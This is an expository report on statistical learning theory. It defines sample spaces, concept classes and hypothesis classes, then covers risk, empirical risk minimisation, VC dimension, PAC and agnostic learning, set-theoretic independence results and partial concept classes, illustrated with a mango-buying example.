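# Concept class, hypothesis class and sample space: how learning theory defines generalisation error

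## Learning from examples: the setting and its basic quantities

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. A learning algorithm receives a finite list of cases with known outcomes and returns a rule for predicting the outcomes of other cases. The theory centres on how often that rule will be wrong on cases outside the list, a rate called the risk, the true error or the generalisation error. No one can calculate this rate from the data alone, because it depends on unseen cases. Any theorem about it presupposes three sets: a sample space, a concept class and a hypothesis class.

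### Instances, labels and data generators

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to predict whether a mango is good. The shopper judges each mango by two numbers, its colour (from 0 for dark green to 1 for dark brown) and its softness (from 0 for rock hard to 1 for mushy). The shopper has already bought and tasted a batch of mangoes.

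The pair of numbers is the *instance*, written x, and it comes from a set X of possible instances, here the unit square. The outcome to be predicted is the *label*, y, from a set Y; here y is 1 for a good mango and 0 for a bad one. An instance together with its label is an observation, and the *sample* S is the list of n observations given to the learner. A prediction rule h is a function from X to Y. In the mango problem, each rule marks out a region of the square and predicts "good" inside it and "bad" outside. The learner is an algorithm that takes a sample and returns a rule.

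The theory connects the mangoes already tasted with those still on the stall through a *data generator* P, a probability distribution on pairs (x, y) that the learner does not know. P consists of a distribution over instances, which fixes how often each combination of colour and softness occurs, and, for each instance, a probability that its label is 1. That probability need not be 0 or 1, because two mangoes of the same colour and softness can taste different. When they do, no rule based on those two features alone will be right about both.

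The standard assumption is that every observation, in the sample and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same distribution P. Skalse (2023) notes in *VC Theory Overview* that an instance that is improbable in training is therefore equally improbable when the rule is used. The theory does not cover a shopper who learns on one variety of mango and then moves to a market that sells another. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption substantial, a version of the old philosophical premise that nature is uniform.

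### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A *loss* function ℓ puts a number on a prediction's mistake. For labels from a short list the usual choice is the zero–one loss, which is 0 when the prediction equals the label and 1 when it does not. For numerical outcomes, such as a temperature, a common choice is the squared loss, (h(x) − y)². The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss on a new observation from P:

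R_P(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Under the zero–one loss, the risk is the probability that h gets a new label wrong. The subscript P matters because the same rule can have a low risk under one data generator and a high risk under another. Whether a given risk is good also depends on the Bayes risk, which is the lowest risk that any rule can have under P. Excess risk is the amount by which a rule's risk exceeds the Bayes risk or some other stated benchmark.

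Since the learner does not know P, it cannot compute R_P(h). It can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the sample:

R_S(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

A rule that misjudges three of twenty tasted mangoes has empirical risk 0.15. The obvious way to learn is to fix a class H of candidate rules and return one with the lowest empirical risk in H. This is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. The definition does not specify how to choose H or how to choose among rules that tie for the lowest risk.

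For a single rule h chosen before anyone looks at the data, the empirical risk is a good estimate of the risk R_P(h). Its expected value is R_P(h), and by the law of large numbers it converges to R_P(h) as n grows. For a rule with risk 0.1 and a sample of 100, the standard deviation of the empirical risk is 0.03.

### Why a good fit can mislead

ERM chooses its rule after seeing the sample, so the argument no longer applies. Suppose there are a thousand worthless rules, each right on half of all cases, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that a given rule is right on all ten observations in a sample is 1/1024. The probability that at least one of the thousand is right on all ten is about 62 per cent, and ERM then returns a rule with empirical risk 0 and risk one half. The problem comes from choosing the lowest of many estimates, even though the estimate for any particular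 rule is sound on its own.

A memorising rule gives each instance in the sample its recorded label and every other instance the label 0. If the shopper measures colour and softness so finely that no two mangoes ever have the same measurements, this rule has empirical risk 0 on every sample, not just on lucky ones. On new mangoes it always predicts "bad", so if half of all mangoes are good, its risk is one half, and tasting a million more would not lower it. This failure is usually called overfitting. A rule's *generalisation gap* is its risk minus its empirical risk. Since the empirical risk here is 0, the gap equals the risk.

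Bernoulli's theorem states that the relative frequency of one event approaches its probability over many independent trials. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) wanted this to hold for a whole class of events at once, so that the largest difference between frequency and probability over the class tends to zero. For learning, the relevant events are the mistakes of the rules in H. The frequency of the event "h errs" is the empirical risk of h, and its probability is the risk. If convergence is uniform over H, a large enough sample will very probably make the gap between empirical risk and risk small for every rule in H, including whichever one ERM returns. Vapnik and Chervonenkis pointed out that uniform convergence can fail even in the simplest examples, so the class must satisfy some condition to guarantee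 it.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Such a condition is better based on the variety of labellings that H can produce on a finite set of points than on the number of rules in H. Most interesting classes contain infinitely many rules, but a finite sample cannot distinguish two rules that agree on all its instances.

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. A class H *shatters* a set of d instances if, for each of the 2^d ways to assign 0s and 1s to them, some rule in H produces that assignment. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. Proving that the dimension is at least d requires only one shattered set of size d, while proving that it is less than d requires showing that H shatters no set of that size.

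If H shatters the set of instances in a sample, and no instance occurs twice, ERM reaches empirical risk 0 whatever the labels are. This holds even for labels assigned by coin toss, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the rule has found a real relationship between instances and labels. The memorising rule belongs to the class of all rules that label finitely many instances 1. That class shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

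Threshold rules on the number line show how to compute the VC dimension. A *threshold* rule labels x as 1 from some point t upwards and as 0 below it; the class also includes the rule that never predicts 1. Thresholds shatter the single point 0.5, since t = 0.3 labels it 1 and t = 0.8 labels it 0. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) explains why they cannot shatter two points a < b. As x increases, a threshold rule can go from 0 to 1 but never back, so no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1. On n distinct points, they produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labellings, one for each position of t relative to the points.

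An *interval* rule labels x as 1 between two endpoints and as 0 everywhere else. The class also includes the empty interval, which labels every point 0. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues find the VC dimension of this class by inspection in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. Given the points 0.3 and 0.6, the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 contains only 0.3, 0.5 to 0.7 contains only 0.6, 0.2 to 0.7 contains both, and 0.8 to 0.9 contains neither, so intervals shatter this set of two points. For any three points a < b < c, an interval that contains a and c must also contain b, so no interval produces the labelling 1, 0, 1. Intervals therefore cannot shatter any set of three points, and their VC dimension is 2.

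### An example with two data generators

With data to fit, these two classes are enough to illustrate most of the distinctions in the subject. We will use two data generators, both with instances distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

- Generator G1 gives x the label 1 from 0.4 upwards, and 0 below.
- Generator G2 gives x the label 1 only between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0 elsewhere.

In both generators, a random error then reverses each label with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. An instance at 0.5 therefore has the label 1 with probability 0.9 under either generator. At 0.8, the probability of the label 1 is 0.9 under G1 and 0.1 under G2. Below 0.4, it is 0.1 under both.

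The hypothesis class is either the thresholds or the intervals. On the range from 0 to 1, every threshold rule is also an interval rule (the interval from t to 1, or the empty interval), so moving from thresholds to intervals only adds rules. The pattern behind G1 is a threshold and therefore also an interval, but the pattern behind G2 is an interval that no threshold can reproduce.

An invented sample of eight observations from G2 shows ERM at work on both classes. The random error has struck once, at 0.31.

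| Instance | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label before errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label in the sample | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds can label these eight points in nine ways. The best labelling, given by any t above 0.17 and no higher than 0.31, gets only the last two points wrong, so its empirical risk is 0.25. ERM can return any t in that range. In the larger class of intervals, the one from 0.25 to 0.7 fits all eight labels, so its empirical risk is 0. It fits the true pattern better than a threshold does at the right end, where the labels fall back to 0, but it also fits noise by extending left to include a point whose label is an error. The empirical risk does not distinguish fitting the pattern from fitting the noise.

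### Where the definitions come from

The theory has roots in probability and in the study of computation. Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before the full proofs appeared. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, notes that the three-page announcement already gave building learning algorithms as the reason for wanting a uniform law of large numbers. It did not yet spell out what is now called the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. Bottou credits their later work with dividing the analysis of learning into questions of approximation (how good the available rules are), estimation (how well data identify a good one) and computation. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the subject through computational complexity. Valiant's learner had to recover an unknown Boolean function, a function of true-or-false variables, from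 positive examples that arrived with frequencies "determined arbitrarily by nature". It could also ask an oracle about particular cases. It had to produce, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision demanded, a program that, with high probability, missed only a small fraction of the positive cases and never accepted a wrong one. The model became known as probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning.

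In 1989 Blumer and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They extended Valiant's model from Boolean functions to regions of ordinary space and proved that, computing time aside, a class of target rules is learnable under every distribution of instances exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Their theorem assumes that some rule in the class produces every label without error, which neither G1 nor G2 would allow. In 1992 David Haussler, one of Blumer's co-authors, published a generalisation based on decision theory, in which instances and labels follow a joint distribution and a loss function scores the predictions. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, adopted a model close to Haussler's but focused on efficient computation instead of sample sizes. They used the word "agnostic" for learning with virtually no assumptions about the target, though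 they still assumed that the examples were independent. They found strong evidence that even simple conjunctions of Boolean variables are hard to learn efficiently in this setting. Their definitions also gave separate names to the distributions assumed possible (the assumption class) and to the rules that set the standard (the touchstone class). *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) follows the textbook account, which combines Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory with Valiant's.

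A learning problem in this tradition involves three sets. The *sample space* Z contains every possible observation, normally all pairs of an instance and a label. In the example, each observation is a number from 0 to 1 paired with a 0 or a 1. The *concept class* C contains the data generators that might be producing the observations, which are G1 and G2 in the example. The *hypothesis class* H contains the rules the learner may return, here the thresholds or the intervals.

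## The sample space: what counts as an observation

In the running example, the sample space Z consists of two copies of the unit interval, one for each label, and the generators G1 and G2 are probability distributions over Z.

### Other uses of the term

Blumer and colleagues use "sample space" to mean a set of whole samples. It contains every finite list of instances labelled by a single rule in the class under study, so unlike Z, it depends on the class. For thresholds, it excludes a list with label 1 at 0.2 and label 0 at 0.8, because no threshold produces those labels, although both pairs belong to Z.

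The term "sample space" has a broader meaning in probability theory. The entry *Sample space* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines it as the set of all elementary outcomes of an experiment, with a probability measure on a suitable collection of its subsets. If the experiment is to pick one mango and record its colour, softness and taste, the sample space can be Z. For a batch of n mangoes, the outcomes are lists of n observations, which form the set Zⁿ. A probabilist may also start from a larger set, in which each outcome is the mango itself, including its weight and orchard, and treat colour, softness and taste as functions on that set. In this report, "sample space" always means Z.

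Learning theory uses probabilities on both Z and Zⁿ, so it helps to keep the two apart. The risk of a rule is the probability, on Z, that it makes an error on one new observation. The chance that a sample is misleading is a probability on Zⁿ. In the earlier case of a thousand worthless rules, the 62 per cent chance that some rule looks perfect is a probability on Z¹⁰, and that rule's risk of one half is a probability on Z.

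### Observed labels and hidden values

Kearns and colleagues model the process behind the data as a black box that takes an instance and outputs a value. They distinguish the range Y′, the values the box can output, from the observed range Y, the values the learner receives. Suppose each kind of evening sky has a certain probability of rain the next day. Y′ is then every number from 0 to 1, but the forecaster's records, and so Y, contain only 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The sample space is the set of pairs of an instance from X and a value from Y, so even a sky with a 0.9 probability of rain is always paired with 0 or 1.

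The learner may still predict values in Y′, which the loss function then compares with observations from Y. If the hidden probability is q and the prediction is p, the expected squared loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. For q = 0.9, a prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09 and a prediction of 1 has 0.10. Under the zero–one loss, the best prediction is instead 1, which is wrong one time in ten, while 0.9 is always wrong because it never equals a recorded label. A learner can therefore aim for the hidden probability without observing it, but only under a suitable loss.

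G1 can also be described by giving each instance a hidden probability of label 1, with no errors, instead of using a threshold pattern with random errors. Kearns and colleagues call a function that assigns such probabilities a probabilistic concept. Both descriptions give the same distribution on Z, so they are the same data generator, and no amount of data could show which description is true.

### How the instances affect the class

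Leaving a measurement out of X can raise the Bayes risk, but the choice of X also partly determines what a hypothesis class can do. For example, linear separators in the plane label one side of a straight line 1 and the other 0. They shatter the corners of any triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and either side can have the label 1.

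No set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the others, no line gives it the label 0 and the others 1. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3, which matches the general value of n + 1 that Blumer and colleagues give for n dimensions.

Suppose that in some variety of mango the softness score always equals the colour score, so that every instance lies on the diagonal of the square. A straight line can cross the diagonal only once. Separators can therefore still label two points on the diagonal in all four ways, but they cannot label three successive points 1, 0, 1. The VC dimension falls to 2, although the shopper is still using the same straight lines.

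This calculation takes X to be the diagonal. If X is instead the whole square and P puts all the probability on the diagonal, no sample will ever contain three points that the class can shatter. The class still has VC dimension 3, because the VC dimension depends only on which instances X contains, however probable they are.

Extra coordinates can have the opposite effect. If we replace each number x in the running example with the pair (x, x²), the instances lie on a parabola. A straight line can cross the parabola twice, so a linear separator can pick out an interval. The pattern behind G2 assigns label 1 exactly when −x² + 1.1x − 0.28 is at least 0, and this expression is linear in x and x². Labels along the curve can change at most twice, so the VC dimension is 3. The second coordinate adds no information, but it lets linear separators reproduce a pattern that no threshold on x could.

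### Where the observations come from

The standard assumption is that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Without independence, a large sample may be no more informative than a small one. Suppose a stallholder cuts a hundred slices from one mango and the shopper records each as a separate observation. Each record, taken alone, follows P, but all hundred are identical, so the empirical risk of any rule is 0 or 1, whatever its true risk. Even agnostic learning theory assumes independence. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) allows any distribution on pairs of an instance and a 0/1 label, but its learner receives independent draws from that distribution.

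It matters that training data and new cases share a source because R_P(h) measures error on new observations from P. If someone trains a rule on P and uses it on cases from another generator Q, its risk is R_Q(h), which a sample from P does not estimate. For example, the threshold at 0.4 has risk 0.1 under G1. Under G2 it is wrong nine times in ten on instances above 0.7, and its risk is 0.34. More data from G1 would only improve the estimate of the risk under G1.

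The risk can change even when the relation between instances and labels stays fixed. A threshold at 0.5 has risk 0.18 under G1, because it is usually wrong between 0.4 and 0.5 and usually right elsewhere. If the new instances all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, with half of them between 0.4 and 0.5, the risk rises to 0.5.

Some problems draw training and test examples from different distributions by design. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learners that receive only instances with the label 1 but must predict on the full distribution. Medical records, for example, list confirmed cases of a condition but rarely show that a patient does not have it. A rule that labels everything 1 fits any such sample but is wrong about every patient without the condition.

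Some classes can still be learned, because the training examples come from the test distribution restricted to the label 1. If the true pattern is an interval and the labels contain no errors, the learner can return the shortest interval that covers the sample. This interval contains no negative instances, and the positive instances it misses at the two ends become less probable as the sample grows.

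### Events without a probability

The risk of h is the probability that h errs, so the event that h errs must have a probability. Every subset of a countable sample space can have one. The standard uniform distribution on the unit interval, however, leaves some subsets without a probability. The subsets that have one are called measurable.

It is not enough for each rule in a class to be measurable. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, gives an example that assumes the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the whole line. Under this assumption, the points of the unit interval can be ordered so that only countably many come before any given point. The class contains the whole interval and, for each point, the set of points up to it in this ordering. These sets are nested, so the VC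 dimension is 1.

Suppose the true label is always 1, and the learner returns the smallest set in the class that contains the whole sample. This is empirical risk minimisation with an empirical risk of 0. But the returned set is countable, so it has probability 0 under the uniform distribution, and the rule's risk is 1 at every sample size. The usual proof of uniform convergence fails here because it requires the probability that some rule fits one sample and does badly on a second. For samples of size one, this happens when the second point comes later in the ordering than the first. Averaging over the first point and then the second gives 0, while the opposite order gives 1, so the event has no well-defined probability.

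Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, constructed a similar failure without the continuum hypothesis. They did not rule out a different learner succeeding on their class. Pestov's *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) gives some reason to expect one, because it shows that under Martin's axiom, an assumption weaker than the continuum hypothesis, every class of finite VC dimension has a successful learner. The usual remedy is a condition on the class as a whole. Hanneke and Moran require, roughly, that a parameter identifies each rule and that the prediction is a measurable function of the parameter and the instance together. Thresholds satisfy this, with t as the parameter, and so do most classes of practical interest.

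### A problem that the axioms do not settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019), found a case in which learnability depends on how large an infinite set is. Their problem resembles that of a website owner who must choose one advertisement. Each advertisement interests a known set of visitors, and the owner wants the one whose set is most likely to include the next visitor. The observations have no labels, so Z is the set X of possible visitors. A chosen set has a loss of 0 for a visitor inside it and 1 for a visitor outside.

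In the difficult version, X is the unit interval and the learner may return any finite set of points. The unknown P puts all its probability on finitely many points, so every subset of X is measurable. A single sample size must work for every such P. Given a sample of that size, the learner must, with probability at least 2/3, return a finite set that contains more than 2/3 of the probability under P. It cannot simply return the sample, because if P is uniform over a million points, a sample of a hundred covers at most one ten-thousandth of the probability. The learner therefore has to add points it has not seen.

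On the natural numbers, three observations are enough. The learner returns every number from 0 up to the largest of the three. It fails only if all three fall in a lower part of the distribution that holds at most two thirds of the probability, which happens with probability at most (2/3)³, or about 0.30. The method works for any countable set, since we can list its members and use their positions as the numbers.

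The unit interval is uncountable, so no such list exists. Under the continuum hypothesis, the ordering described above offers a substitute. Given three points, let a be the last of them in that ordering. The other two belong to the set of points before a, which is countable and so can be listed. Let b be whichever of the two comes later on this list. The third point is then among the finitely many entries before b, so a and b determine a finite set that contains all three.

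Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues call this a monotone compression scheme, here from three points to two. They proved that a learner exists exactly when, for some m, a scheme reduces m + 1 points to m. A learner yields a scheme because it must sometimes recover a point missing from its sample. If it never did, it would fail on a uniform distribution over a set more than one and a half times the size of the sample.

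The size of X determines which schemes exist. Here ℵ₀ is the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size, and so on. A scheme from k + 2 points to k + 1 exists exactly when X has size at most ℵₖ. The unit interval therefore has a learner if its size is ℵₖ for some finite k, and none if it is larger than all of these. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are compatible with both possibilities, so they neither prove nor refute that a learner exists. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls such a statement "independent" and uses "undecidable" only for questions that no Turing machine can answer in finite time.

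Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, replied that the result depends on accepting any function as a learner. The learner described above relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that the necessary orderings exist but gives no way to compute them. Hart showed that no learner on the unit interval satisfies Borel measurability, a regularity condition that excludes such constructions.

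The argument is easiest to follow for a continuous compression scheme, which must always drop the point in the same position, such as the largest, because switching positions would require a jump. Infinitely many sets then shrink to the same smaller set, and no finite set can contain them all. Hart concluded that learning in this problem is impossible rather than undecidable. Hart also called the unit interval "a bit of a red herring", since the rational numbers would work equally well for identifying visitors.

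Either of Hart's changes settles the question. The answer is no for measurable learners on the unit interval and yes for a countable domain. The positive answer has little practical value because a computer that stores each visitor as a 64-bit number has a finite X, and the learner can satisfy the definition by returning all of X without looking at any data.

The independence result matters more for the general theory. The VC dimension has finite character, meaning that finitely many points and rules are enough to prove it is at least d. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues showed that no dimension with this property can characterise learnability in their problem.

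Later papers found similar independence in bandit learning and in proper multiclass learning. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra found it in positive-only learning, for deterministic learners that must return a rule from H. Their class contains every one-point set and every set made up of a fixed infinite set A and one extra point, called a marker. A learner that sees many points of A does badly if it returns a one-point set, so it must return A with some marker. But the points of A carry no information about which markers are negative.

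A learner with random numbers can choose from a long list of markers, so that it rarely picks a bad one. A learner without them has to vary its choice with the sample to avoid bad markers. If A is large enough, it contains an infinite subset on which this learner picks the same marker for every sample of a given size without repeated points. A distribution with enough probability on that marker then makes the learner fail. The size that guarantees this is larger than that of any set obtained from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. On every domain smaller than ℵ_ω (the first size above all the ℵₖ), including every countable domain, three combinatorial conditions on the class determine within ZFC whether a learner without random numbers can succeed.

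## The concept class: which data generators are considered possible

A *concept class* C is the set of probability distributions on the sample space Z that the person setting up a learning problem considers possible. In the running example, C contains only G1 and G2. A wider class might contain every generator whose labels follow some interval except for random errors at a rate of up to 0.2. Theorems about learning guarantee a good result under every P in C, but not under other distributions.

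Kearns and colleagues call the set of data generators considered possible the assumption class. Valiant's model describes this set less directly, through a class of functions that might produce the labels.

### From Boolean targets to joint distributions

In the modern form of Valiant's model, instances are drawn from any distribution D and labelled by a target function f from a class F of Boolean functions. The learner sees pairs (x, f(x)) and knows F, but doesn't know f or D. Each choice of D and f fixes one distribution on Z. Kearns and colleagues call the set of all these distributions the functional decomposition using F.

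For example, F might contain the conjunctions of n true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ and not x₃". Each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions. With four variables, there are 81 conjunctions, out of 65,536 ways to label the 16 possible instances. The concept class is still infinite, because each conjunction can be paired with any distribution over the instances.

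*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes an algorithm that exploits F. It starts with the conjunction of all eight literals (four variables and their negations) and deletes any that a positive example contradicts. If the instance 1100 has the label 1, the target cannot contain "not x₁", "not x₂", x₃ or x₄. This inference is valid only because the target is a conjunction and the labels are correct. If a negative example were mislabelled as positive, the algorithm could delete literals that belong in the target.

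Servedio also explains why the model tightly restricts the target f but allows any distribution D. Allowing any D keeps assumptions about the environment to a minimum, as long as the learner trains and predicts in the same environment. Without some restriction on f, the labels could come from fair coin flips, and there would be nothing to learn. The target must also be fairly simple because computing time is limited.

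Some researchers also restrict D, for instance to the uniform distribution. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) consider all distributions of examples that an efficient algorithm can sample. They note that such broad learning problems are still intractable if common cryptographic conjectures hold.

A deterministic target suits few everyday problems. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give the example of a meteorologist whose measurements of temperature, pressure and wind speed are not enough to determine whether it will rain. In another, a borderline applicant's admission to a college depends on which officer reads the file. Kearns and Schapire therefore replaced the Boolean target with a probabilistic concept, or p-concept, which gives each instance x a probability c(x) of having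 the label 1. Valiant's model is the special case in which c(x) is always 0 or 1.

In a p-concept, the probabilities vary in an orderly way and are part of the learning target, unlike errors added to a clean pattern. Kearns and Schapire give the example of the word "tall". The greater a person's height, the larger the share of people who will call that person tall, so c never decreases as height increases. The class of all non-decreasing p-concepts contains the one behind G1, whose probability of label 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.4, but not the one behind G2, whose probability falls back to 0.1 at 0.7.

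Some such structure is necessary because no two days have exactly the same weather, so a forecaster cannot estimate c(x) by counting how often it rained after conditions x. The forecaster has to pool similar days, which makes sense only if similar days have similar chances of rain. Some classes of p-concepts have enough structure to be learned efficiently. Kearns and Schapire found efficient algorithms for the non-decreasing class and for some classes in which the uncertainty comes from unmeasured variables.

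Haussler's 1992 framework goes further and allows any set of joint distributions of instances and labels, including the set of all of them. For labels 0 and 1, this largest set consists of every combination of a distribution D with a p-concept, because any joint distribution splits into those two parts. For numerical labels such as temperatures, it also includes every possible spread of outcomes around each prediction. Kearns and Schapire remarked that this generality kept Haussler from obtaining efficient algorithms or good lower bounds on sample size. The assumption class of Kearns and colleagues is equally general, but they treated it as a setting to choose for each problem, with Valiant's model and the p-concept model as two of the choices.

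### Four settings, from narrow to wide

Most theorems use one of four concept classes. The first two depend on a class F of rules, which in this table is the class of intervals.

| Setting | Generators in the concept class | Example with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | The labels always follow some rule in F | G2 without its random errors |
| Noisy realisable | The labels follow a rule in F, and chance then reverses each one at a fixed rate below one half | G1 and G2 |
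| Any deterministic labelling | Each instance has one fixed label, whether or not F contains the pattern | Labels that alternate across ten bands |
| Any joint distribution | No restriction | Labels from a fair coin |

Definitions of the realisable setting differ in strictness. Hanneke and Moran require only that the class contain rules with risk arbitrarily close to 0. For example, if the true pattern is a threshold at exactly 0.4 and the class contains only thresholds above 0.4, no rule is perfect but the setting still counts as realisable. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, requires the hypothesis class to contain every possible target. A looser condition would require only a rule that agrees with the target wherever D has probability. But if the same rule has to work for every D, the two conditions are equivalent, because D could be concentrated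 on a single instance where the rule and target differ.

Diochnos uses the term "random classification noise" for the reversal of labels at a constant rate η. If a rule disagrees with the true pattern on a fraction r of instances, its risk is η + (1 − 2η)r. For the threshold at 0.5 under G1, r is 0.1, which gives the risk of 0.18 found earlier. When η is below 1/2, the risk increases with r, so the noise does not change which rule is best. At η = 1/2 the second term is zero, so every rule has a risk of 1/2 and the labels carry no information.

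Malicious classification noise does not fit into a concept class. An adversary chooses the label at random times and may take the earlier examples into account, so the observations are no longer independent draws from a single distribution P on Z.

The settings are ordered from narrow to wide, except that neither of the two middle ones contains the other. Ten alternating bands are a deterministic labelling that no interval can produce, even with random noise. G1 and G2 give some instances the label 1 with probability 0.9, which no deterministic labelling does.

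In 1994 Kearns and colleagues gave the name *agnostic PAC model* to the third setting, in which F contains all Boolean functions and the only assumption about the target is that one exists. Today the term usually refers to the fourth setting, as in Hanneke and Moran's work. G1 and G2 are therefore outside the agnostic PAC model of 1994 but inside the current one, although the 1994 paper's general definition covers them both.

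The deterministic and probabilistic versions differ less than they appear to. Suppose each instance came with an extra number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and had the label 1 exactly when u is at most c(x). The labelling would then be deterministic, but a learner whose rules ignore u would face the same problem as before. Another apparent difference is that a probabilistic sample can contain the same instance once with label 0 and once with label 1. Kearns and colleagues removed this difference in one of their proofs. Every rule gets exactly one of the two observations wrong, so deleting both does not change which rule fits best.

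### What authors mean by "concept class"

Servedio defines a concept class as "simply a set of concepts over X", where a concept is a Boolean function. This is the class F of possible targets, and the corresponding set of data generators is the functional decomposition using F. Diochnos also calls the set of possible true labellings the concept class, written C, and distinguishes it from the hypothesis space, from which the learner picks its answer.

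For Hanneke and Moran, a concept class is also a set of functions from X to {0, 1}, but it doesn't restrict the data. They let P be any distribution on instances and labels, and compare the learner's risk with the lowest risk of any function in the class. In the terms of Kearns and colleagues, their concept class is a touchstone class, and their assumption class contains every joint distribution. Calling a concept class learnable can therefore mean either that a learner succeeds if the labels come from the class, or that it does nearly as well as the best function in the class wherever the labels come from.

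Hu and Peale (2022), in *Comparative Learning*, point out that realisable and agnostic learning each use a single class, but for different purposes. They separate these purposes by using a source class, which contains the possible true labellings, and a benchmark class, which sets the standard for the learner's error. One of their examples, which shows how much the source class matters, divides X into two infinite halves. The source class contains every rule that labels the whole first half 1, and the benchmark class contains every rule that labels the whole second half 1. Each class allows any labelling of the other half, so both have infinite VC dimension.

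Even so, a learner that always predicts 1 meets the standard without seeing any data. It is always right on the first half and makes the same predictions as every benchmark rule on the second, so no benchmark rule can beat it. If the source were unrestricted, the infinite VC dimension of the benchmark class would make the task impossible. Hu and Peale proved that how much data is needed depends on the largest set of instances that both classes shatter, and here no instance belongs to such a set.

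Their proof combines a source rule and a benchmark rule into a new function that gives the rules' label where they agree and is undefined elsewhere. Such functions can also express assumptions about data that a class of ordinary functions cannot.

### Partial concepts

Suppose the shopper believes that there is a clear gap between good and bad mangoes, with no borderline cases. This is a *margin* assumption. It constrains the labelling and the distribution of instances jointly, because the distribution must avoid the boundary of the labelling, wherever that is. A functional decomposition cannot express this link because it combines every target with every D, including distributions that put all the mangoes right next to the boundary.

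In 2021, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, developed a theory for such assumptions. A *partial concept* is a function that gives each instance the value 0, 1 or "?", where "?" means undefined. A total concept has no undefined values. A distribution P is realisable by a class of partial concepts if, with probability 1, any finite sample from P agrees with some concept in the class that is defined on all its instances. For a threshold at 0.4 with a margin of 0.05, the partial concept is 0 up to 0.35, undefined between 0.35 and 0.45, and 1 from 0.45 upwards. No generator that it describes ever produces an instance in the gap. (Valiant's 1984 paper also had a "don't know" symbol, but it stood for missing coordinates of an instance, as Servedio points out.)

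Partial concepts can also express the assumption that data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Alon and colleagues mention photographs of animals, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. If the surface is known, as with the mangoes whose colour and softness scores always match, shrinking X to that surface is enough. Partial concepts can also handle an unknown surface, because each concept can be undefined outside its own surface.

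The definition of VC dimension is the same, except that a shattered set must show every pattern of 0s and 1s, and undefined values do not count. Suppose all instances lie in a ball of radius R, and a linear separator divides the two labels with a margin of at least γ on each side. Alon and colleagues showed that the VC dimension is then of the order of R²/γ², however many coordinates the instances have. If R is ten times γ, the VC dimension is of the order of 100, whereas ordinary linear separators on a million coordinates have VC dimension 1,000,001.

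Such a class can shatter 100 points, for example one on each of 100 perpendicular axes at distance R from the centre. For any labelling, the vector with coordinate 0.1 on each axis with a 1-labelled point and −0.1 on each axis with a 0-labelled point has length 1. The plane through the centre perpendicular to this vector separates the 1s from the 0s, and each point is R/10, which is γ, from the plane. With more points, some labellings would force some of them closer to the boundary. *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (2026) extends the bound to a broad family of spaces with other measures of length.

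Filling in the undefined values of partial concepts, so that each becomes a total concept, can destroy learnability. Alon and colleagues proved this with a class of partial concepts on the natural numbers that has VC dimension 1, but for which every such filling-in produces a class of infinite VC dimension. The partial class is learnable, because they also proved that a class of partial concepts is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) notes that, in the realisable setting, such a class needs no more data than a total class of the same dimension, up to a constant factor.

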